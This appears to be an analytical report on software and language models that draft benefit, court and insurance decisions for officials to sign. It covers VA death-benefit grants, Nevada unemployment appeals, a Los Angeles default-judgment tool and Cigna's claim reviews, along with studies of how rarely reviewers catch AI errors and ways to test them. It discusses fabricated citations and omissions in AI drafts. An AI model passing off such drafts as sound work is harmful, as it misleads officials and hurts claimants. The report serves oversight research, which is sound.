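Most of the software described so far gives an official a number, a category or a code. Some American agencies and courts now use or test software that writes the findings, or the whole decision, for a person to sign. The people who sign these decisions have between about a second and half an hour to check each one, and one kind of decision goes out with no human signature.

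### Survivors' benefits with no reviewer

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays a monthly benefit to the families of veterans who died because of their military service. Since May 2020, software has decided some of these claims. It extracts data from scanned documents such as the death certificate, applies fixed rules, and produces the decision, the payment and the letter to the family. The software can only grant a claim. If the rules do not allow a grant, staff gather the evidence and decide the claim.

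*Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), a report by the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general, confirms that software can grant a claim, from application to letter, without human involvement. The inspector general reviewed two samples of 80 grants made between September 2023 and August 2024 and estimated from them that at least 8,000 of about 8,100 grants had a legal or procedural defect in the decision or the letter.

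Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, often leaving out the documents that showed the claimant was the veteran's spouse. At least 7,000 omitted the "favourable findings", facts settled in the claimant's favour, such as a link between the death and military service. The law requires the department to state these findings, and they bind whoever decides a later claim. The letters' "Findings of Facts" section usually just referred the family to a general list of legal criteria.

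Most of the grants were justified, even when the letter was defective. The inspector general estimated that at least 2 per cent of them led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million over the year. A missing finding would harm a family later, if the department looked at the claim again and reopened a question it had already settled.

The figure of 8,000 also includes trivial defects, such as internal summary sheets that listed information in the wrong order. Nearly all the decisions lacked a long explanation that the department's manual required at the time, but staff told the inspector general that human claims processors often left it out too. The inspector general did not do the same check on decisions written by people, so its figures cannot show that the software's letters were worse.

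An analyst noticed the missing evidence and reported it in April 2020, but the department closed the report that month without changing anything. Later checks missed the problem because the quality checklist for automated decisions covered whether the grant was correct, but not whether the letter met the legal requirements. The inspector general reviewed 20 more decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar errors.

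At a House subcommittee hearing in July 2026, a VA technology official, Robert Orifici, said that a trained employee decides every disability claim. He added that the tools support human decisions and do not replace them, according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. His statement is consistent with the inspector general's findings because survivors' claims are not disability claims, but a listener could easily have thought that people decide every claim. Congress may have thought so too. A 2022 law required the VA to explain how its modernisation plan would follow several principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". The plan did not mention that software was already granting some death benefits without human involvement.

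At the same hearing Nikki Budzinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that the VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. Meanwhile the workload has grown, and GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports that the department processed a record 3 million compensation and pension claims in the 2025 fiscal year. Orifici's statement could remain true even if each remaining examiner has very little time. Budzinski also said that the department punishes staff who miss production targets, which gives them a reason to spend less time checking what the software proposes.

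### Rating software that staff can overrule

When staff decide a veteran's disability claim, rating software suggests the percentage of disability and the date payments should start. It also displays a warning if the decision seems to break a rule. Staff can change the suggestion or ignore the warning, but must give a reason. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) estimates that staff made 50,800 such overrides between April and September 2024.

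About 24,100 of these overrides changed a suggested rating or start date, or dismissed a prompt about extra money for housebound veterans. The inspector general judged all of them warranted from a sample of 46, so a few per cent could still have been wrong. The other 26,600 dismissed warnings about unnecessary medical re-examinations or about rating the same symptoms twice. The inspector general found that staff should not have made about 5,200 of these and had inadequately explained another 4,700 that were right, together 37 per cent.

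Staff were therefore wrong in roughly one override in ten. The inspector general checked only whether each override followed the rules, while the studies of Swedish employment officers and American bail judges measured whether overrides led to better results, so the staff's record looks much better than theirs partly because it was judged by a different standard. The software was also sometimes plainly wrong, and an earlier inspection had found that the tool for calculating start dates produced inaccurate ones.

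Calculating an override rate from the 50,800 overrides would require knowing how many suggestions and warnings staff saw. The inspector general also sampled only overrides, so it did not look for cases where staff should have overruled the software and didn't. The department assigned override reviews to its own quality teams in January 2018, but removed them from the teams' duties in July 2020. It is now testing a dashboard of overrides, due by the end of 2026.

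From December 2021, in an earlier project, the department used a software tool to collect and summarise blood-pressure readings from treatment records as evidence for decisions. Fox News, citing Military.com, reports that the tool led to wrongful decisions on veterans' claims.

### Nevada's drafted appeal rulings

In Nevada, people who disagree with a decision about their unemployment benefits can appeal to an appeals referee, who holds a hearing and writes a ruling. In 2024 the state's employment department hired Google to provide a language model that would write the first draft of the ruling. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the software would read the hearing transcript and the documents, look up Nevada's unemployment law and past appeals, and recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. The referee would sign the draft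 if they agreed with it. If they disagreed and revised it, the department would investigate the discrepancy.

Officials' estimates of how long this would take have changed. The table compares the 2024 plan with what Carl Stanfield, the department's chief information officer, told reporters for Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), and with the estimates in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* (March 2026).

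| Date of estimate | Software's draft | Referee's check | Writing the ruling without software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Five minutes in all, in some cases | Included | Several hours |
| May 2025 | 2 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes | 15 minutes to a day |
| March 2026 | 5 minutes | 10 to 30 minutes | 10 minutes to several hours |

By the 2026 estimates, a simple ruling that a referee could write in ten minutes would take at least 15 with the software, and only the longer cases would save time. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, argued in 2024 that the software would save time only if the review was "very cursory". Shah's claim is too strong for the longest cases, where a careful half-hour check could still replace hours of writing. It seems right for the five-minute review, because a hearing can last up to five hours and nobody can compare a ruling with a transcript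 of that length in five minutes.

Stanfield answers that the referees were at the hearing and "know what they're looking for". This is an advantage, because a referee may remember that a witness hesitated or contradicted herself. But referees have up to 30 days to issue a ruling, and memory fades in that time.

Nevada's employment department, DETR, made some of its claims of success before the software was in general use. Route Fifty wrote in May 2025 as if referees were already working with it, and quoted the state's estimate that it made the process four times faster. In an award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the department claimed to have cut turnaround times by up to 75 per cent, an equivalent figure. In March 2026 the department was still planning to start using the tool "in the coming weeks", because its accuracy had been disappointing. The earlier figures probably came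 from tests. Little of the reduction in the state's backlog can be credited to the software, because the backlog had already fallen from more than 40,000 appeals to fewer than 5,000 when Gizmodo reported on the plan.

In the department's tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to use all the documents. Christopher Sewell, the department's director, says both problems have been fixed. The contract requires the software's decisions to be correct 90 per cent of the time, as judged by state workers, and the state wants a somewhat higher rate.

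Mistakes about facts matter most for claimants. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot replace the referee's judgment on questions of fact with its own. If the software invents a fact and the referee signs the ruling, a court may be unable to overturn it.

By September 2026 the department was using the software, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026). State senator Dina Neal said nobody had reviewed where the system had failed or automation bias might have occurred. She wants an audit, and a legislative committee has approved drafting an oversight bill for the 2027 session. Senator Edgar Flores said lawmakers had heard of people who were denied benefits and could not reach a person during the appeals process. It is unclear whether the drafting tool was involved in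 those cases.

Utah uses software at the step before a decision is drafted. Novatio Solutions' *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026), a vendor press release, describes a chatbot that questions claimants and then writes summaries, timelines and legal notes for the officials who decide their claims. The officials still write their own decisions, but from facts the software has gathered and arranged. The company says the project took nine weeks from concept to live use, and it gives no error rate.

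### Checking debt judgments in Los Angeles

When a company sues someone over a debt and the person does not respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, which lets it win without a trial. Only 6 per cent of defendants respond in debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. Court staff have to check that the company has met the legal requirements, because usually nobody else will. They review up to 30,000 requests a year and spend an average of four minutes on each, although the files average about 55 pages.

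In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 judgments that the court had granted to companies that buy up old debts, and found that its review had missed many defects. In 4 per cent, a defect should have prevented any judgment, for example because the company had sued too late. Another 10 per cent should have been for less money, and 32 per cent contained errors that the company should have corrected before judgment. The researchers sampled 92 requests before knowing the result. The court had granted all of them, although six had a defect serious enough to require rejection. The court used no software for these approvals, so they show the high human error rate against which any assistant it adopts can be judged.

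The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build software that turns the filings into searchable text and finds the pages relevant to each legal requirement. A language model then copies out the relevant quotations and tables. The software discards any quotation it cannot find in the original file, and the model then writes "satisfied" or "not satisfied" with a short explanation. The reviewer sees this recommendation beside the quotations and can open the pages they came from.

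To test it, the team trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the software. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Averaged across the requirements, students with the software were right about 94 per cent of the time, compared with about 88 per cent for the others. They were also 26 per cent faster. The table shows accuracy on five of the seven requirements. On the other two, everyone was right at least 95 per cent of the time.

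| Requirement | Students alone | Software alone | Students with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date proven and claim made in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount of the debt proven | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's last known address proven | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Ownership of the debt proven | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Sum requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Most of the improvement came from the software. It averaged about 93 per cent alone, and the extra percentage point from adding a student was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence that the software helps people, but weak evidence that adding a person gives better results than the software alone. Still, students caught most of the software's mistakes, and the result was better than in most earlier experiments, where people working with software did worse than the software alone.

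Students with the software sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a requirement that an unaided student had judged correctly. When checking whether the address was proven, they caught just one fewer genuine defect than the unaided students.

The evidence about the worst errors is also limited. Only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group were of cases that should have been rejected outright. Based on the reported percentages, unaided students rejected eight of these and students with the software rejected nine. The result for inflated claims is stronger. Students caught about 17 of 18 with the software and 11 of 18 without it.

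The students were new to the work, but they had a checklist and more time than the court's attorneys. From the reported times, students with the software needed a little over four minutes per case, and the others almost six. So the software let beginners do a more careful review in about the time attorneys already spend. The court could use the gain to check more thoroughly, and some of its judges are considering stricter rules on evidence. It could also keep the present standard and cut the time per case. Worledge and colleagues say the next step should be a trial closer to real court work.

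### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that a system at Cigna, an American health insurer, allowed the company's doctors to reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit", a former Cigna doctor said, according to the Becker's article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

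Cigna's PxDx system compares the treatment in a claim with the diagnosis. It is not a language model and does not write a reasoned decision. Cigna is a private company, so its doctors are not street-level bureaucrats. But their signatures served a legal purpose similar to a benefits official's, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

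Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests, and that nobody is denied care, since the review happens after treatment. Patients can still receive an unexpected bill, however. Calling PxDx a simple sorting tool also makes the doctor's role harder to justify. Someone should open the file if comparing two codes isn't enough to settle a claim, and if it is enough, the doctor adds only a signature.

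Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, alleging that it had failed to examine claims individually as California law requires. Hilton, in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, reports that Judge Dale Drozd rejected some of their legal claims but allowed them to amend the complaint. The *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) names six plaintiffs, but only two remained after one dropped out under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August. When the two sides asked for more time in another *Joint Stipulation* (2026) later that month, the court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed on behalf of all affected patients. No court has ruled on whether a 1.2-second sign-off counts as a doctor's review.

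### Language models and child-welfare notes

Child-welfare agencies keep long written notes on each family, which a language model can sort or summarise. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tried this with a large Canadian agency that was worried about keeping some families under supervision for too long. In the first month of ongoing supervision, a caseworker and the family agree on a plan with goals, such as a parent learning to control his anger. The researchers used Llama 3.1, which they could run without sending confidential notes to an outside company, to pick out later notes relevant to those goals. They compared its choices with their own labels.

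They concluded that such tools could alert workers to progress or to a case going off course. But the tools failed to recognise developments that only a social worker's trained judgment could identify, which is where staff most wanted help. For example, a note that a father attended six anger-management sessions is easy to match with the goal. Whether his children are less afraid of him is harder to tell, and the evidence may be spread over several visits or not written down at all.

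This research used existing notes, and no caseworker signed anything the model wrote, so it gives no evidence about how often caseworkers would correct a draft. It suggests that a model's summary could be accurate about appointments and still miss why a worker was worried.

### How often reviewers change the drafts

None of these agencies publishes how often its reviewers change what the software has written, and no such figure seems to be available from any other agency that uses AI to draft benefits decisions. The closest figure is the VA's count of overrides, but it covers calculations and warnings, and there is no total from which to calculate a rate. Nevada has published an accuracy target but no record of what referees did with the drafts. The Los Angeles study measured corrections, but they were made by students in an experiment. Britain has a monthly accuracy figure for its matched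 medical codes, but it may only show how often staff left the code unchanged.

The missing number would be especially useful in Nevada because the state also tests how often the drafts are right. Suppose the live drafts reach the wrong result in 10 out of 100 appeals, the most the contract allows, and referees change the result in four. Even if all four changes are correct, six people or employers still receive a wrong ruling.

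Nevada should be able to calculate the figure, since it planned to investigate every ruling on which a referee and the software disagreed. Like the Home Office's list of reasons, that plan misses the cases where the person and the software agreed. The state could have a second referee listen to recordings of a few dozen hearings each month and write rulings without seeing the drafts. Comparing those rulings with the signed ones would show how many wrong drafts got through.

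## How checking a draft differs from checking a score

Without published figures on how often officials correct drafts, predictions about drafts rely on research about scores. That research applies only partly, because an official has to do more to disagree with a draft than with a score.

### Writing the reasons and reading them

In an invented unemployment claim, a woman resigned from a warehouse and mentioned in passing that the night shift was unsafe. Her employer wrote that she left for personal reasons. She can get benefit only if she had a good reason to resign.

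Suppose the software gives the claim a 70 per cent chance of being ineligible. The official still has to read both statements, form a view and write her reasons. The score may push her towards refusal, but to justify refusing she has to search the file for facts, and she will probably come across the remark about safety.

If the software drafts the refusal, the caseworker reads a finished argument that quotes the employer's letter, states the rule and applies it. Nothing in it prompts her to ask about the night shift. She can agree by signing, but to disagree she has to find the remark, phone the woman, decide whether the danger was serious enough and write a new decision, losing all the time the draft was supposed to save. That is a much bigger obstacle than the tick-box Home Office staff face when they reject a recommendation.

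A draft is easier to check than a score in one respect, because a caseworker can compare its statements with documents such as an employer's letter, whereas a score of 70 per cent contains no statements to look up. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and others, in which 206 law students read legal complaints using software. Highlighting passages in the original cut their time by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. A draft that links each finding to its source page may therefore help more than a fluent summary of the file.

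### What can go wrong in a draft

The table uses the warehouse claim to show four kinds of error.

| Error | Example | How a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The draft omits the remark about safety | Read the whole file |
| Misread document | The draft gives the date of the employer's letter as her last day at work | Open the letter |
| Wrong rule | The draft applies the test for people who were sacked | Know the law or look it up |
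| Unsupported reason | The draft states that she never complained to her manager, though nobody asked her | Look for the source and find none |

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal uses of AI, argues that a reviewer can check a misquotation against the record but can find an omission only by redoing the work. The claim about omissions is slightly too strong, because a referee who ran the hearing may remember the missing testimony, and a list of legally required findings would have exposed many of the gaps in the veterans' death-benefit letters. But a list cannot include a fact that matters only in one case, such as the night shift, so the drafted refusal could be wrong even if every sentence in it were true.

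Software could also look for omissions. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a tool meant to point them out to a reviewer. But if the checking software resembles the drafting software, it may miss the same facts.

Good writing makes other errors harder to notice. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested language models on the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which includes writing a judgment. The models cited statutes that did not exist and applied real ones to irrelevant points, yet GPT-4.1's text was almost indistinguishable from a professional's. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but they write at least as well, so a reviewer can't rely on clumsy prose to signal errors.

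A citation can also be real but not support the argument. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that commercial legal research tools often cite cases that do not stand for the principle claimed. A reviewer who confirmed only that the case existed would miss this. Even invented cases can go unnoticed. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes one set that neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court caught, and the court relied on the cases in its order.

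### What the reviewer knows and the software does not

Human review is most useful when the reviewer has facts that are missing from the file, as Nevada's referees do after hearing witnesses. Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that AI drafts of doctors' replies to patients often missed clinical context, which the doctors then had to add.

An official who has only the file has no knowledge of the case that the model lacks, so her review is a second reading of the same documents. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that had seemed to show people and a language model doing better together than apart. They found that participants' knowledge, which the model lacked, probably contributed to the gain. Some of it may have come from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest, which takes no skill at spotting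 its mistakes. They expect people's advantage in knowledge to shrink as models learn more.

This applies less to benefits than to general knowledge, because the facts of a claim, such as what happened in a particular warehouse last March, aren't in a model's training data, and somebody has to ask for them. If a draft saves an official ten minutes, calling the claimant may be a better use of that time than rereading the draft.

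### When an edit counts as an override

An official either follows a recommendation or departs from it when it is a score or a category, but she can change a draft by any amount, from one word to all of them. In a trial reported in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) measured how much text machine-drafted questions to claimants and employers shared with the versions officials finally submitted. Officials used 22 per cent of the drafts unchanged and discarded only 1 per cent. The override rate was therefore 1 per cent if only discarded drafts count, or 78 per cent if edited drafts count too.

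Neither figure would be very useful for decisions. Deleting "not" from "the claimant is not eligible" changes one word and reverses the outcome, while a heavy rewrite for style may leave a false finding in place. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that researchers who study replies to patients often use a similar measure, edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. An agency would learn more by counting separately how often staff changed the outcome, a finding of fact or only the wording.

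### Ten findings and a tired reviewer

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a draft contains ten findings and each has a 98 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is 0.98^10, or about 0.817, so about 18 per cent of drafts would contain at least one error.

Suppose also that the reviewer catches and corrects 40 per cent of errors. That reduces the error rate for each finding from 2 per cent to 1.2 per cent. The chance that all ten findings are right is 0.988 to the power of ten, or 0.886, so about 11 per cent of the decisions she signs contain at least one error. The table shows this percentage for other values.

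| Each finding right | Reviewer catches nothing | Catches 40% | Catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 26% | 10% |
| 98% | 18% | 11% | 4% |
| 99% | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| 99.5% | 5% | 3% | 1% |

Raising the accuracy of each finding from 98 to 99 per cent helps more than a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of flawed drafts, since 10 per cent of the more accurate drafts would be flawed without any review. But, as with the DWP's medical codes, better software helps only if checking does not slacken too much. If the reviewer's catch rate falls from 80 to 40 per cent at the same time, the share of flawed decisions rises from 4 to 6 per cent. Longer decisions are riskier. At 98 per cent accuracy per finding, a third of drafts with twenty findings would contain an error.

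Real errors would not be independent. If software misreads a payslip, it may get the earnings, the dates and the entitlement wrong together, so the errors would be concentrated in fewer decisions. Many errors would also leave the outcome unchanged. However, the calculation leaves out missing facts, since it counts only the findings in the draft.

Flawed decisions in 11 per cent of cases may still be an improvement. Magesh and colleagues cite a federal figure that 44 per cent of food stamp refusals are incorrect, though that figure seems to include procedural mistakes.

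### Why rare errors are harder to catch

When errors are rare, a reviewer catches fewer of them per hour of checking. Suppose each finding takes 30 seconds to check against the file and the reviewer again notices 40 per cent of errors. If each finding is right 98 per cent of the time, she checks 125 findings for every error she catches, which takes about an hour. At 99.5 per cent, she checks 500, which takes more than four hours. Because she sees only the errors she catches, in this second case she would think the software was right 99.8 per cent of the time. A busy official could reasonably conclude that her time is better spent elsewhere.

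*Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of medical summaries written by language models, in which 1.47 per cent contained hallucinations and 3.45 per cent contained omissions. It argues that errors this rare are easy to miss individually but accumulate over thousands of documents. This is a plausible argument about attention, but not a measurement of it. An experiment with caseworkers, described below, found no sign that they agreed more readily with a better chatbot, though 45 questions may be too few for anyone to become complacent.

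### Doctors and AI-drafted replies

The invented detection rate of 40 per cent is roughly what doctors achieved in one experiment. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the experiment, published by Biro and colleagues in 2025, in which 20 primary care doctors edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to correct the errors adequately, so they caught 25 to 35 per cent. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error.

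The doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, but 65 to 75 per cent of the errors got through, so they must have edited about three in ten of the faulty drafts without correcting the error. Counting edited drafts would therefore have overstated how well they caught errors. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

This was a small simulation, and the doctors had no medical relationship with the patients. But errors were probably more common than in practice. In a 2024 study by Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, 7 per cent of replies drafted by GPT-4 would have been unsafe if sent unedited. If doctors missed 70 per cent of those, about five in every 100 replies sent to patients would be unsafe.

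Hospital staff have often ignored AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4 per cent of the drafts. Ignoring a draft is easy when a doctor can type two lines instead, but an official who must issue several pages of findings has much more reason to use the software's text.

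Human checking works better on some medical documents. *For the record*, a review article on software that writes up consultations, reports that checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Misheard words are often obvious, which may explain much of the difference. The article also reports that omissions are hard to spot, and that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note.

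### Caseworkers with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a suggested answer that looked like a chatbot's. The researchers made some suggestions wrong on purpose, so that between 53 and 100 per cent were right.

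On average the suggestions helped. The control group got 49 per cent of answers right, and people whose chatbot was almost always right got 76 per cent. But on the questions where the researchers had planted wrong suggestions, unaided caseworkers got 38 per cent right, and a wrong suggestion lowered this by about 18 points. On the easiest of these questions accuracy fell from about 75 per cent to 30, so many people got a question wrong that they would have got right on their own.

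Caseworkers also rejected good advice. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65 per cent correctly. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (0.04), and they agreed with it about as often whether it was accurate or not. Experience made little difference.

The results do not transfer directly to officials. These caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims, the questions were difficult, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. An official who consults the manual could do better. But some real tasks may be harder for the software. A chatbot built for such caseworkers got 85 per cent right on 89 multiple-choice questions but 76 per cent when it had to write its own answers.

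### Unemployment officials in Colorado

The trial by Magesh and colleagues is the closest to live benefit decisions. It took place at Colorado's labour department with eight of the officials who decide unemployment claims. The software suggested topics to follow up and drafted questions for the claimant or employer, but it did not draft decisions. Officials could edit, delete or add to the questions. They worked on past claims, with the software in some weeks and without it in others, and produced 788 questionnaires.

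Everyone found the tool useful, but it saved an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be chance (p = 0.8). It made simple cases a little faster, but in complex ones editing the draft took as long as the draft had saved on writing. Members of the department's quality team compared questionnaires without knowing how they had been written, and did not clearly prefer those written with the software.

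Magesh and colleagues found no evidence that officials relied on the drafts too much. Their best support for this is that the quality team strongly preferred edited drafts to unedited ones, so the editing improved them. But nobody planted errors, so the trial can't show how many bad questions officials would have let through. The officials were also volunteers or chosen by managers, and had no backlog. Their unaided questionnaires beat the ones the department had originally sent on the same claims by 56 per cent to 26, which suggests that they took more care than usual. A poor question also does less harm than a poor refusal, which can leave a claimant without an income rather than just waste some of her time.

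### Whether drafts are worse than scores

These experiments do not establish that people defer more to drafts than to scores. Radiologists deferred heavily to a suggested category alone in a study cited by *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine. When the suggested category for a mammogram was wrong, correct ratings fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers. The review says fluent text plausibly makes the problem worse, but found no study that had tested this directly.

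People do not always trust AI too much. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds of second readers reaching the right final decision were about twice as high after a wrong first reading by AI as after a wrong one by a person. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (81 per cent) than when a person did (85 per cent).

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of hiring software, proposes a useful experiment with four groups. One would work alone, one would see the software's prediction, one would see the prediction with reasons linked to evidence, and one would use software that can decline to answer. A version for benefit officials, all deciding the same past claims, would need a fifth group that receives full drafts. Colorado's trial shows that an agency can spare staff for a study like this at ten claims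 per official per week.

### Ways to test the reviewers

Planting errors in drafts is the most direct way to measure how many a reviewer catches. An agency can plant an omission by deleting a finding, but someone has to write other kinds of errors believably. Planted errors also have to be about as rare as real ones, or reviewers will be more alert than usual. The test needs many cases, because an official who typically catches 40 per cent of errors might easily catch two or six out of ten, so the results are more reliable for an office than for one person. Biro and Gosciak both used this method in experiments, but no benefits agency appears to have published results from live work.

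Liu and colleagues tested how well software finds planted errors in legal citations, using 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 found 84.4 per cent of the errors, but its overall score implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were right. Staff who had to dismiss about six in ten warnings as false would probably start to ignore the warnings.

A blind second decision, like the one suggested above for Nevada's appeals, can reveal missing facts as well as wrong ones. It takes at least as much time as deciding the case again. In the Los Angeles court audit, law students spent an average of 14.1 minutes on each reading, and three students read each case, for a total of about 42 minutes. Even these careful readers disagreed about the last payment date and time limit in 12 per cent of cases, so a disagreement between two officials does not prove an error. American unemployment agencies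 already audit a random sample of decisions every quarter, according to Magesh and colleagues. The agencies could ask auditors to decide some of those cases before seeing what the software wrote.

An agency can measure how much a draft changes an official's mind by recording her view before she sees it. Recchia and colleagues did this by asking people for probabilities before and after they talked to the model. Someone must also establish the right answer to know whether the change was an improvement. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, AI support changed radiologists' conclusions in 128 of 500 readings of brain scans, 104 times for the better and 24 for the worse. For benefit decisions, the official would have to read the file first, which would use up much of the time the draft saves, so an agency could do this only for a sample of cases. Committing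 to a view may also make her harder to persuade, as it did in the experiments on scores.

Software can easily log how long caseworkers take, but only very short times are strong evidence that they aren't checking. In Gosciak's study, caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with the chatbot and 38 without it, and still followed many of its wrong suggestions.

Appeals are also easy to count, and Magesh and colleagues list them among the outcomes that future trials should measure. But they arrive months after the decision, and only some people appeal. In unemployment insurance, employers can appeal too, so appeals can reveal some wrongful grants as well as wrongful refusals. An appeal tests the first decision only if whoever hears it reviews the evidence afresh. If software drafts both the first decision and the appeal ruling, it could misread the same document twice, and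 the agency would count the failed appeal as evidence that the first official was right.
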